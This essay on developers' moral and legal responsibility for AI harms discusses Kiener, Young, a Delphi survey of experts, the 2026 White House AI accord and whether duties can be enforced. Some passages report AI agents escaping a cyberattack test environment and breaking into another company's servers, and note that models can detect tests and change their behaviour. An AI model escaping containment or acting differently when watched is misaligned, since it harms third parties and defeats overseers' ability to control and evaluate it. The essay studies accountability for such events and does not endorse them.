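Many of the people who build or use an AI system meet both conditions. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, the owner, fits tyres that grip badly in the wet. The software mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but both Carol and Dan must answer to the victims. So must any testers, designers and consultants who contributed. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices for everyone when more people share it. A small contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer, but it does not remove it.

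Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because we cannot question everyone who contributed, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can volunteer to answer, which lets others hold her answerable without treating her unfairly. A company can also do some of the answering. Hugging Face can question OpenAI without first finding out which engineer configured which server, though OpenAI should not then use the company's name to hide what its leaders decided.

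Kiener's account is persuasive about answering for harm. It allows that there may still be too few people to blame, although Kiener doubts that we need blame unless the answers reveal fault. It also cannot explain what grounds a developer's duties, because it applies only to people who already had an obligation to guard against the harm. For a contributor, that obligation might come from her role, from what she knew or from the natural duty not to endanger others.

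### Sharing responsibility for a race

Some harms come from the way a whole industry works. Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, discusses clothes made in sweatshops. One American retailer she describes had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. A factory owner who underpays his workers can say competitors would undercut him if he paid more, and shoppers can say they have never met the workers. Young would still punish owners who break the law, but she argues that everyone who takes part in a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame.

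This responsibility is mainly forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. Gunnemyr explains in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that what each person should do depends roughly on their power, privilege, interest and collective ability. *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) applies the social connection model to AI, partly because people who label data for AI systems often work in conditions much like those in sweatshops.

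Competition between frontier developers also fits Young's description if it exposes the public to serious danger while making a few companies more powerful. An executive has the power to propose common testing standards to other companies. A well-paid researcher is privileged because she can risk her job more easily than a data labeller can. People in danger have the strongest interest in change, and colleagues who already trust one another are well placed to act together. An engineer who says her manager makes the decisions may be right about a particular release, but she could still join others in asking for better rules.

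Gunnemyr objects that taking part is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility. A group that could protect children from sexual exploitation with little sacrifice may have to do so even if it has no connection with the trade. He thinks the connection often matters because participants tend to cause the injustice, benefit from it or be able to reduce it. This seems right, and it means Young's model combines several grounds. The model also leaves people so much choice about what to do that we can rarely say who has failed to meet their responsibility. For the Hugging Face break-in, it is more useful to ask who neglected which precautions.

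### What 272 experts thought

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants rated only risks they said they knew about, so 34 to 163 people assessed each one.

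The panel rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and the group made up of governments, regulators and standards bodies did so for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the panel considered them among the most vulnerable. One participant thought that giving them responsibility would misplace accountability, whereas Young thinks even victims share some responsibility.

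Such ratings are good evidence about who is able to reduce a risk. Experts know, for example, that a safeguard in a widely used model can prevent many kinds of misuse at once. The ratings are weaker evidence about duty, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating covering all three. A retired surgeon who lives next to a hospital would score highly for capability, but she has no duty to work there. We cannot tell how much of the developers' high score reflects the experts' belief that developers have an obligation.

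The panel also leaned towards people who worry about AI. Some had nominated themselves, and 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. A more representative panel would not settle who is responsible either, since Saeri and colleagues note that disagreements about responsibility are largely normative and that more data would not resolve them. Developers would not lose a duty if the experts changed their minds. The experts' agreement does make it less likely that people who assign duties to developers are mistaken about what developers can do. But the study treats each developer as one actor, so it does not help us choose between the company, its chief executive and an engineer.

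### Refusing, warning and resigning

An employee who finds a danger should usually begin by telling someone who can deal with it. Little is lost if she is wrong, so she doesn't need to be certain. Going public can end her career and may harm the company unfairly. The philosopher Richard De George proposed a stricter test for it. Under his test, she may go public if the company threatens serious harm and she has tried her superior and every other internal channel. She must do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking out will bring about the necessary change.

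His test suits a faulty car better than a model whose dangers are uncertain, because staff may have good reason to worry long before they have proof. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against those who go public after other channels fail. If employees have a duty to warn, a company's leaders have a duty not to make it needlessly risky for them to do so.

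Being replaceable does little to weaken an employee's duty not to endanger people herself, even if refusing a task seems pointless because somebody else will do it. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to switch off the monitoring on a dangerous test, and a colleague will do it within the hour if she refuses. Kiener's treatment of backup causes suggests that this is a poor excuse for complying, because if she switches it off, she has contributed to any harm that follows, while the colleague who was ready to step in has not.

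Being replaceable matters more when someone refuses or resigns only to prevent something. Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought George could reasonably care about what he himself does as well as about the result. That gives George a reason to decline, but it doesn't show that declining would make anyone safer. Twenty engineers who refuse together, however, may stop a test that none of them could stop alone. And even if others could easily do an employee's job, they may be unable to report what she witnessed, as was the case with the team that saw the agents' traffic in May.

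Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned the public about AI on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He also said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior people admitted their fear more freely in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger estimated the danger at more than 10 per cent within the next decade, a longer period than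 Coxon's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Their statements are good evidence of what some insiders believe, but not that those beliefs are true. The public has a strong interest in knowing what insiders believe, and outsiders could not easily have found out. Forlini (2026), in *But he fails to answer the most essential question*, complains that Coxon did not say what people should do. Someone who warns of a danger need not know how to stop it, but the warning is more useful if they identify the source.

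Hubinger kept his job, and someone with his fears could defend staying if their work made the company's models safer than a replacement's would. They would have to check from time to time that it did, because a good salary makes that easy to believe. Coxon can no longer refuse a task at Anthropic. Gunnemyr observes that Young does not say whether people lose their responsibility when they stop taking part. If responsibility also depends on what someone can do, Coxon still has some. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, and he can still help legislators understand how these companies make decisions.

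## Do voluntary commitments create duties?

Three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, leaders of six AI companies signed a short pledge at the White House to control and audit their most powerful models. No law required them to sign it or to keep it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but a president can't make a pledge binding by calling it so. Any new duties the companies acquired that day came from signing. They may instead have acknowledged duties they already had, in which case a developer that refused to sign has those duties too.

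### When does a pledge count as a promise?

A man who tells his friends that he is going to run a marathon does not wrong them if he gives up after two weeks, but if he has told a blind runner that he will be her guide, giving up would normally wrong her. He knows that she wants to be sure of having a guide, he tells her he will do it to make her sure, and they both understand this. In these conditions, Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), nobody could reasonably reject a principle requiring him to turn up unless he has a special justification or she lets him off. Only she can let him off, since his assurance would be worth little if he could cancel it whenever he liked.

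Goodin thinks that promises bind because other people rely on them when making plans. On Scanlon's account, the runner has a complaint even if the man drops out the next morning, before she has planned anything, because she wanted to stop worrying about it. Scanlon also recognises a weaker duty for people who have promised nothing. If I have led you to expect something and you will lose by relying on it, I must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, perhaps by warning you in time. So a company that announces a safety policy without promising to keep it may still owe people notice before dropping it.

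Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace object that Scanlon's explanation is circular. The runner trusts her guide partly because she thinks promises bind, so her trust cannot be what makes them bind. They conclude that the explanation also needs the social practice of promising. Their objection does little to excuse a company that publishes a signed pledge, because the company is plainly using that practice.

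A more awkward problem is that people may not believe the company. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta, who used to lead responsible AI policy at Google, describes the American and European public as very sceptical about AI. A pledge that convinces nobody gives no assurance, so on Scanlon's account a company with a long record of breaking its word might have fewer duties than an honest one. The philosopher David Owens avoids this result by holding that a promise gives the other person authority over whether the promisor does what he promised, even if she expects him to let her down.

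### Who can release the companies?

Companies made their best-known pledges to governments. If the government was the only recipient, it could release them, much as Ben could tell Ana to forget the fifty euros. But according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the leaders who signed the 2026 pledge said its measures would give customers and the public confidence that the technology was working as intended. Offering this assurance is close to Scanlon's description of a promise. If the companies promised the public something, the president cannot release them from it, even if he loses interest.

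Members of the public cannot each release a company from its commitments, so the best substitute is probably a law that a legislature passes on everyone's behalf. Companies that signed an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023 said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. This condition is reasonable because the companies cannot bring it about alone, though they can lobby for weak regulations.

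### From the first pledges to the 2026 accord

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) describes the eight commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to help people identify AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society and use AI on problems such as climate change. President Trump later revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained.

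At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made more demanding commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework and say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below that point, it would not develop or release the model. However, each company could choose that point itself.

Anthropic had already made a similar pledge in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

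Anthropic probably did not break a promise by using its power to amend the policy. The policy had allowed the company's board to amend it from the beginning, and a later version warned that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, so people who read it closely had less assurance than a plain promise to pause would have given them. But a guide who tells the blind runner that he will come unless he changes his mind has promised her nothing, and Anthropic surely wanted its pledge to give people more assurance than that. An engineer who took a job there because of the pledge could still complain if Anthropic had encouraged her to think it was firm. Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments, and its own board cannot release it from those.

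The pledge of 29 September 2026 has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its four points ask each company to:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that ensure the models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways";
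2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that the company fixes any problems;
3. partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether they are working as intended;
4. designate an independent committee of its board of directors to oversee these teams and auditors, receive their reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems they find.

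Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, adds that the companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The four points do not require this, since a company could satisfy the third by hiring an auditor who visits once a year.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to negotiate national security agreements with companies for the US government, doubts that the document commits anyone to anything. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody could ever prove it false. They use "will" only for holding regular meetings to set standards. Martin is right about those words, but The Tribune quotes firmer closing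 lines, in which the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. A member of the public could reasonably take that as a promise.

The companies have since made parts of the accord more definite. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed that, by the end of the year, they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they plan to put the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but if its board committee has not met by the deadline, the company can still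 say that it aimed to meet it.

### Have companies kept their word?

Wang and colleagues assessed how well the 16 companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator, for example, was whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they did not.

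The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest developers, took the top six places with at least 60 per cent each. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company had a perfect score. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

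A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish what they were doing, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some signatories do little model development, so they had few weights to guard. High scores do not show whether a promise changed a company's behaviour. OpenAI might have tested its models for dangers even if it had promised the White House nothing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done within six months of making a commitment, and explain what they would have done without it.

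OpenAI's high score also did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in about a year and a half later. None of the 30 indicators concerned whether a company could keep its models inside a test environment. OpenAI had promised to test its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the agents escaped from one of those tests. A company could therefore have kept all its 2023 promises and still have wronged Hugging Face.

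### Should we want voluntary commitments?

Companies can act on a pledge much sooner than legislatures can pass a law. The six signatories gave themselves three months to hire auditors, whereas New York's RAISE Act takes effect about eighteen months after the legislature passed it. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try out different ways of meeting a commitment, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and use the same approach in countries with different laws. If five companies monitor their agents in five different ways, a legislature can also find out which works before making any compulsory. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

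The main argument against relying on the accord is that companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Brookings Institution, 2026). The third point could allow this, because the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are working as intended, and the company decides what it intends. If it intends to check its agents' internet traffic once a month, and does so, it passes the audit. Critics in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* also complain that the signatories did not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how anyone would measure them.

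The four points also do not require a company to publish the auditor's findings or to stop a release because of them. People may still feel safer, and Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can create the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the people who wrote it knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, which is why an executive order followed. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the promised regular meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs are already suing the companies for allegedly coordinating to slow down AI development.

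Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares voluntary commitments by frontier developers with five other arrangements: American courts' use of sentencing software, American regulation of medical devices, the EU AI Act, Britain's AI Safety Institute and international nuclear inspections. Rost rates each arrangement as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, whether outsiders can correct or stop a system, whether the people affected can challenge decisions, whether decisions are made at the right level, and how well the arrangement copes with failures. Medical device regulation is strong on accountability, for example, because the regulator can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation.

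Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest of the six institutional designs, but includes them because they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. The 2026 accord partly meets the test of accountability that he takes from Bovens, because the auditor provides some information and a committee can demand explanations. But the committee belongs to the company's own board, and no outside body can impose consequences.

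His ratings are one person's judgments, and he asks other researchers to repeat them. He also concedes that his comparison cannot distinguish between two explanations for why oversight gets weaker as AI systems become more capable. Voluntary commitments may work poorly because companies designed them to be weak, in which case an auditor with real powers would help. Or oversight may fail because recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which would be a problem for a regulator with legal powers too.

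### How a pledge can gain legal force

In an AFP interview for CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, the French lawyer Eric Barbry asked who would punish companies that broke the accord, but he also thought that voluntary codes "cannot simply be brushed aside". These views are compatible, because a court or regulator can use a pledge as evidence that a company broke some other rule.

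If six leading developers have agreed to have an external auditor, a developer without one will find it harder to argue in a negligence case that auditors are impractical. A company's own pledge can also show that it knew about a danger. But a pledge need not settle what reasonable care is. American courts often hesitate to treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, because companies might then stop setting themselves strict rules. A standard that the whole industry accepts may also be too low. In 1932 an American court held a tug company liable for barges that sank in a storm, because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but the court held that an entire industry can be careless.

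A person can also acquire a legal duty by undertaking to protect someone. If a hotel with no duty to provide a lifeguard announces that it has one, and the lifeguard wanders off, a guest who swam because of the announcement may be able to sue. This resembles Scanlon's account, though courts usually look for evidence that someone relied on the undertaking or that it increased the danger. Hugging Face would struggle to show that OpenAI's promises to the White House led it to leave its servers less secure.

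The other main legal route is rules against deceptive claims. Mehta explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's failure to keep a public commitment as a deceptive trade practice. He calls this the primary means of enforcing the accord that he knows of. Vague wording makes such a case difficult, which is why the December deadlines matter. If a company tells customers it has hired an independent auditor when it has not, the FTC can show that the claim is false without deciding what "robust" means.

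These rules can sometimes stop a company from changing a promise without the other party's consent. Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, promised not to share its customers' personal information. It then rented the information to marketers and changed its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC charged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information that people had provided under the old one. But those customers had already given their information in return for the promise. A developer that openly withdraws a pledge about its future models is in a stronger position than Gateway was, since it is not misleading anyone about what it will do next.

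Enforcement also depends on whether the FTC is willing to act. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Crowell & Moring report that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's task force for coordinating AI policy. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws, as California has done against OpenAI, so enforcement does not depend on the FTC alone.

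### Creating a duty or admitting one

The accord's first point is that companies should stop their models from hacking other people's systems. OpenAI already owed Hugging Face reasonable care to prevent that, so this point only acknowledges an existing duty. The signatories seem to have agreed, since they wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which includes the majority of companies that didn't sign.

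The accord's more specific requirements did create new duties. Before September, OpenAI had a duty to supervise its tests competently, but it could have done so without an independent board committee or an auditor in place by 31 December. Once it agreed to these measures, people had a reason to expect them in particular. A pledge can therefore create a duty, usually by committing a company to a particular way of meeting a duty it already had. A statute can do the same, but it applies to companies whether or not they agree.

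If a signatory has no auditor in January and nothing goes wrong, it has broken its word to the public, though it may have put nobody in danger if its other controls are good. If one of its agents then gets into a hospital's records because nobody was checking the controls, the hospital has a second, more serious complaint, which it would also have against a company that never signed.

A company that withdraws a pledge can therefore cancel only the duties that the pledge added. Anthropic may have been entitled to drop its promise to pause, but it would still have a duty to stop training its next model if the training would expose people to a risk that the company could not justify to them.

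## May a duty that no institution created be enforced?

Not every duty may be enforced. If a neighbour drives you to hospital every week for a year, you owe her thanks. If you never thank her, she may think badly of you, but nobody may fine you or force you to thank her. Most people also think that the rich ought to give away some of their money, but a passer-by may not take a rich man's money and give it to charity. So even if OpenAI had a duty to contain its agents before any statute required it, we still need a reason to think that others would have been entitled to force it to do so.

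### Mill, Kant and Darwall on compulsion

John Stuart Mill seems to hold that every duty is enforceable. In chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (1863), he writes that we may exact a duty from a person "as one exacts a debt", and that we call something a duty only if we think it may be exacted. But Mill uses "exact" broadly, to include punishment by the law, by other people's disapproval or by the person's own conscience. If everyone on the street stops greeting the man who never thanked his neighbour, they have punished him in Mill's sense. Mill adds that we often have good reasons not to use the law. We might like courts to correct every small injustice, but we are rightly afraid of giving officials that much power.

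For Mill, justice differs from generosity because a particular person has a right to what justice requires. Ben can claim his fifty euros from Ana, but no charity can claim a donation from her, even if she ought to give to somebody, because she may choose whom to help and when. Mill counts gratitude as a matter of justice, presumably because we owe it to whoever did us the favour. So courts may be poorly suited to enforcing some duties, even when they are owed to a particular person.

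As Wood (2009) explains, Immanuel Kant divides duties into juridical duties (duties of right), which others may enforce, and ethical duties (duties of virtue), which they may not. Kant thinks that forcing someone to perform an ethical duty violates her rights, whereas Mill thinks that someone forced to do his duty has no right to complain, even if forcing him was unwise.

Duties of right concern outward conduct, such as not stealing or defrauding people. Duties of virtue concern a person's aims, and *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics of Morals* calls them "wide", meaning they leave a person some choice about how to act on them. Some strict duties also fall outside the law. *Perfect duties*, an entry in the Kant Lexicon, gives the example of self-preservation, which a person owes to herself. On Kant's view, a government could make a developer isolate its agents but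 could not make its engineers care about humanity.

Stephen Darwall, who criticised Løgstrup for leaving nobody with standing to complain, holds that every moral obligation involves the authority to make demands. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Darwall (2007) imagines someone standing on your foot. You could wince and hope that he takes pity on you, or you could demand that he move. The demand implies that you have the authority to make it and that he must answer to you if he refuses.

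People other than the owner of the foot also have this standing. Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, distinguishes her individual authority from the representative authority that everybody shares as a member of the moral community. Only she can give the man permission to stand there or forgive him afterwards, but bystanders can hold him to the rule against stepping on people even if she forgives him. Darwall compares this to civil law, where the victim decides whether to sue, and criminal law, where the state decides whether to prosecute. Hugging Face may likewise forgive OpenAI and drop any claim of its own, but it cannot forgive OpenAI on behalf of everyone else the test endangered. California's lawsuit is a civil case, but the state brought it for the public and did not need Hugging Face's permission.

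The authority to demand something does not include the authority to force someone to do it. A bystander may tell a man to keep his promise to attend his daughter's school play, but she may not drag him there. Darwall points out that a legal sanction differs from a gunman's threat because it holds a person responsible for failing to do what the law had the authority to require. This explains why a just sanction requires a duty, but not which duties may be enforced.

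### Four tests

Mill, Kant and Darwall disagree about the nature of duty, but we can draw four tests from their work for whether a duty is suitable for legal enforcement.

1. **Claim.** Does the developer owe the duty to someone who can claim it as a right? If no individual can, a public body needs some authority to make the demand for everyone.
2. **Definiteness.** Can the developer tell in advance what would count as fulfilling the duty? Kant's wide duties fail this test.
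3. **Stakes.** Does enough depend on the duty to justify coercion, given Mill's fear of powerful officials? Closing a company requires much higher stakes than ordering it to pay compensation.
4. **Justification.** Can we justify the coercion to people who reject the philosophy behind the duty? Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint* reports that Darwall's moral community demands compliance only with principles that free and rational people could accept, or at least could not reasonably reject.

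A promise to meet a friend for lunch passes the tests of claim and definiteness, but too little depends on it to justify involving a court. Passing all four tests does not entitle just anyone to enforce a duty, because fair enforcement may require a public authority.

| Source of the duty | Claim | Definiteness | Stakes | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting people at risk | Passes: everyone in danger has one | Passes, though "reasonable care" needs interpretation | Passes for dangerous models | Passes |
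| Vulnerability | Passes if the developer created the dependence; otherwise doubtful | Passes for particular steps, such as giving notice; fails for a general duty to help | Depends on the harm | Doubtful if people do not want the protection |
| One-sided responsibility | Fails for Jonas and Løgstrup | Fails | Passes easily for Jonas; often fails for Løgstrup | Fails without other support |
| Fiduciary relationship | Passes: users have one | Passes for loyalty; doubtful for good faith | Passes for intimate or important advice | Mostly passes |
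| Knowledge | Passes if people are in danger or have entrusted their interests to the developer | Passes for warning; harder for investigating | Depends on the danger | Passes |

The duty not to put people at unjustified risk is the easiest to justify enforcing. Libertarians, Catholics and utilitarians may disagree about much else, but they all think it is wrong to carelessly poison someone's well. Enforcement is harder to justify for the extra care that a developer should take to avoid a disaster that kills everyone at once, because the developer owes this care to a community or to nobody in particular. A state can still demand it under Darwall's representative authority, since people expect a state to protect the community.

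The law can enforce some parts of the duty to protect vulnerable people but not others. If every hospital had a right to whatever help a developer could give, generosity would become a debt, as Mill says of the view that mankind has a right to all the good we can do. No court could say which hospital the developer should help first. But the law can make people help in emergencies. France and Germany both punish someone who could easily help a person in immediate danger and does not. The law can also require a company that has encouraged lonely people to depend on its chatbot to give them notice before switching it off.

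Courts have long required trustees to be loyal, so fiduciary duties are less vague than they may sound. A ban on training a companion chatbot to maximise the time users spend with it would be quite definite, unlike a requirement to change the chatbot only for reasons its users have authorised. Even a contractarian could accept the ban, since users who agreed to the company's terms could not check how it had trained the chatbot.

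The epistemic duty to warn the owner of any system that a developer's agent has entered is definite enough to enforce. The duty to find out whether a model is dangerous is too open-ended, though a law could require an investigation whenever an agent leaves its test environment. Clifford thought the shipowner in his story had no right to believe that his ship was safe. A government can make the owner pay for an inspection and show the passengers the results, but Kant's objection to enforcing ethical duties applies if the government tries to make him doubt that the ship is safe.

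### A demand that nobody can claim

Løgstrup would not have been troubled that his ethical demand is so poorly suited to enforcement. He denies that the woman who shows her friend a poem has a right to the friend's care. Because the demand is unspoken, no official could write down what the friend must do. It also calls for spontaneous concern, which nobody can produce under threat. A judge who fined the friend for glancing at his phone might get him to put it away next time, but could not make him care about the poem.

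Darwall would probably deny that this is a moral obligation at all. He accepts that we can be subject to a requirement even if nobody has the standing to demand that we meet it. Logic requires me not to contradict myself, for example, but I do not normally have to answer to a stranger when I do. He also imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet but believes that nobody, not even God, has a right to this or can hold him accountable for it. Løgstrup traces his demand to God, so it does come from someone, but a secular court has no authority to enforce what people owe to God.

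No law could supply the concern that Løgstrup thought mattered most, but a legislature could still protect people who trust too easily. It might forbid companies to use a lonely man's conversations with a chatbot to sell him things. He would then have a legal right, which we could defend by pointing to the harm he might otherwise suffer or to the company's disloyalty. Neither argument depends on Løgstrup's demand, though someone who accepts the demand would have a further reason to welcome the law.

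### Jonas in a divided society

Jonas's principle concerns the survival of humanity, so enough is at stake, but he bases it on claims about nature that many people reject. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls observes that free people will continue to disagree about religion and philosophy, often without anyone being unreasonable. He argues for what he calls public reason: because the law coerces all citizens, they should defend at least its most basic parts with reasons that others could reasonably accept.

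Suppose a government stops a training run and justifies this by saying that nature contains purposes, and that a world with purposes is better than one without. A physicist may reply that nature has no purposes. A religious believer may reply that God will decide when humanity ends. Jonas calls his premise an axiom, so he has no further argument for either of them. His defenders could say that this does not make him wrong, and that it would be odd to ignore a true principle because some people reject it. But the physicist cannot see that the principle is true, and to her, the government is imposing its philosophy.

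A better reply is that people can support the same rule for different reasons, which Rawls calls an overlapping consensus. Jonas would support compulsory tests for catastrophic risks because he thinks humanity must continue. The believer may think that God has entrusted us with other people's lives, and the physicist may just want her children to grow up. They do not have to settle their disagreement about nature before they vote for the tests.

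Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI*, suggest that human rights could fill this role for AI. They note that people defend these rights by appealing to common human interests, freedom or dignity, and they cite evidence of support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Some critics regard human rights as a Western imposition. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that Western states have sometimes used human rights for their own ends, but reply that anti-colonial movements have also used them to resist outside interference.

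A rule can have wide support without a public justification. If every citizen favoured it for a private reason, perhaps none of them could tell a company why it had to obey. This is less of a problem with catastrophic risks, because almost anyone can offer and accept "this could kill a great many people" as a reason.

The consensus also covers only what people agree on. Jonas's rule that we should give more weight to forecasts of disaster could stop a company from training a model that might help cure cancer. The physicist might support compulsory testing but oppose Jonas's rule, especially if one of her children was ill. To enforce that rule, a government would need further support, such as evidence about how likely the disaster is.

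### From loving your neighbour to a duty of care

Moral duties have become law before, as in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932). In August 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer in a Scottish café. Donoghue said that a decomposed snail floated out of the opaque bottle after she had drunk some, and that it made her seriously ill. Because her friend had paid, she had no contract with the café, and she had none with the manufacturer, David Stevenson. The House of Lords decided by three votes to two that if her story was true, Stevenson had owed her a duty to take reasonable care.

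In *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v. Stevenson*, Lord Atkin observed that judges had sorted duties of care into many categories without explaining what the duties had in common. He thought they all rested on a public feeling that carelessly injuring people is morally wrong. But he recognised that courts could not give a remedy to everyone with a moral claim to one. He therefore turned the biblical command to love your neighbour into the legal rule that "you must not injure your neighbour", and defined your neighbours as the people your acts affect so closely and directly that you ought to have them in mind.

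This change helped the command pass all four tests. Donoghue had a claim because Stevenson could have foreseen that someone like her would drink from the bottle. "Take reasonable care" is more definite than "love". Serious illness is a good enough reason to make a manufacturer pay, and someone who has never read the Bible can see why he should.

When Lord Atkin turned the command to love your neighbour into a legal duty not to injure him, he left out much of the duty to help. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite walk past a wounded man. Judges have usually taken Atkin to mean that the two men behaved badly but would not be legally liable. The judge James Edelman disputes this contrast in his speech *Fundamental Errors in Donoghue v Stevenson?* (Supreme Court of Western Australia, 2014). He reads the parable as showing how the Samaritan became the man's neighbour by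 helping him. He also points out that the law sometimes requires people to act, for example if they have undertaken to do so. In Australia, controlling the source of a danger can be enough. The country's highest court held a local council liable for failing to maintain a bridge that collapsed under a lorry. A developer whose agent has escaped cannot claim to be a mere passer-by, because it controls the agent much as the council controlled the bridge.

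Lord Buckmaster, dissenting in the House of Lords' *M'Alister or Donoghue (Pauper) v Stevenson* (1932), repeated an earlier judge's warning that if courts went one step beyond contracts, there was "no reason why we should not go fifty". But he accepted that a manufacturer who knew that a product was dangerous had to warn people. On his view of the law, a manufacturer of ordinary goods who never checked them was therefore safer from lawsuits than one who checked and found a problem, whereas Atkin's rule made not checking riskier.

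### From human rights to due diligence

A court made the duty in Donoghue law, whereas companies' responsibility for human rights has moved into law more slowly, through legislatures. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which every company should identify, prevent and reduce the risks its business creates for human rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues stress that good intentions are not enough, and that a company developing a new technology must make an informed effort to understand how it will affect people. The Principles deliberately describe a "responsibility" of companies, not a legal duty. Companies have this responsibility even where the government does nothing to protect human rights, but no court can enforce the Principles themselves.

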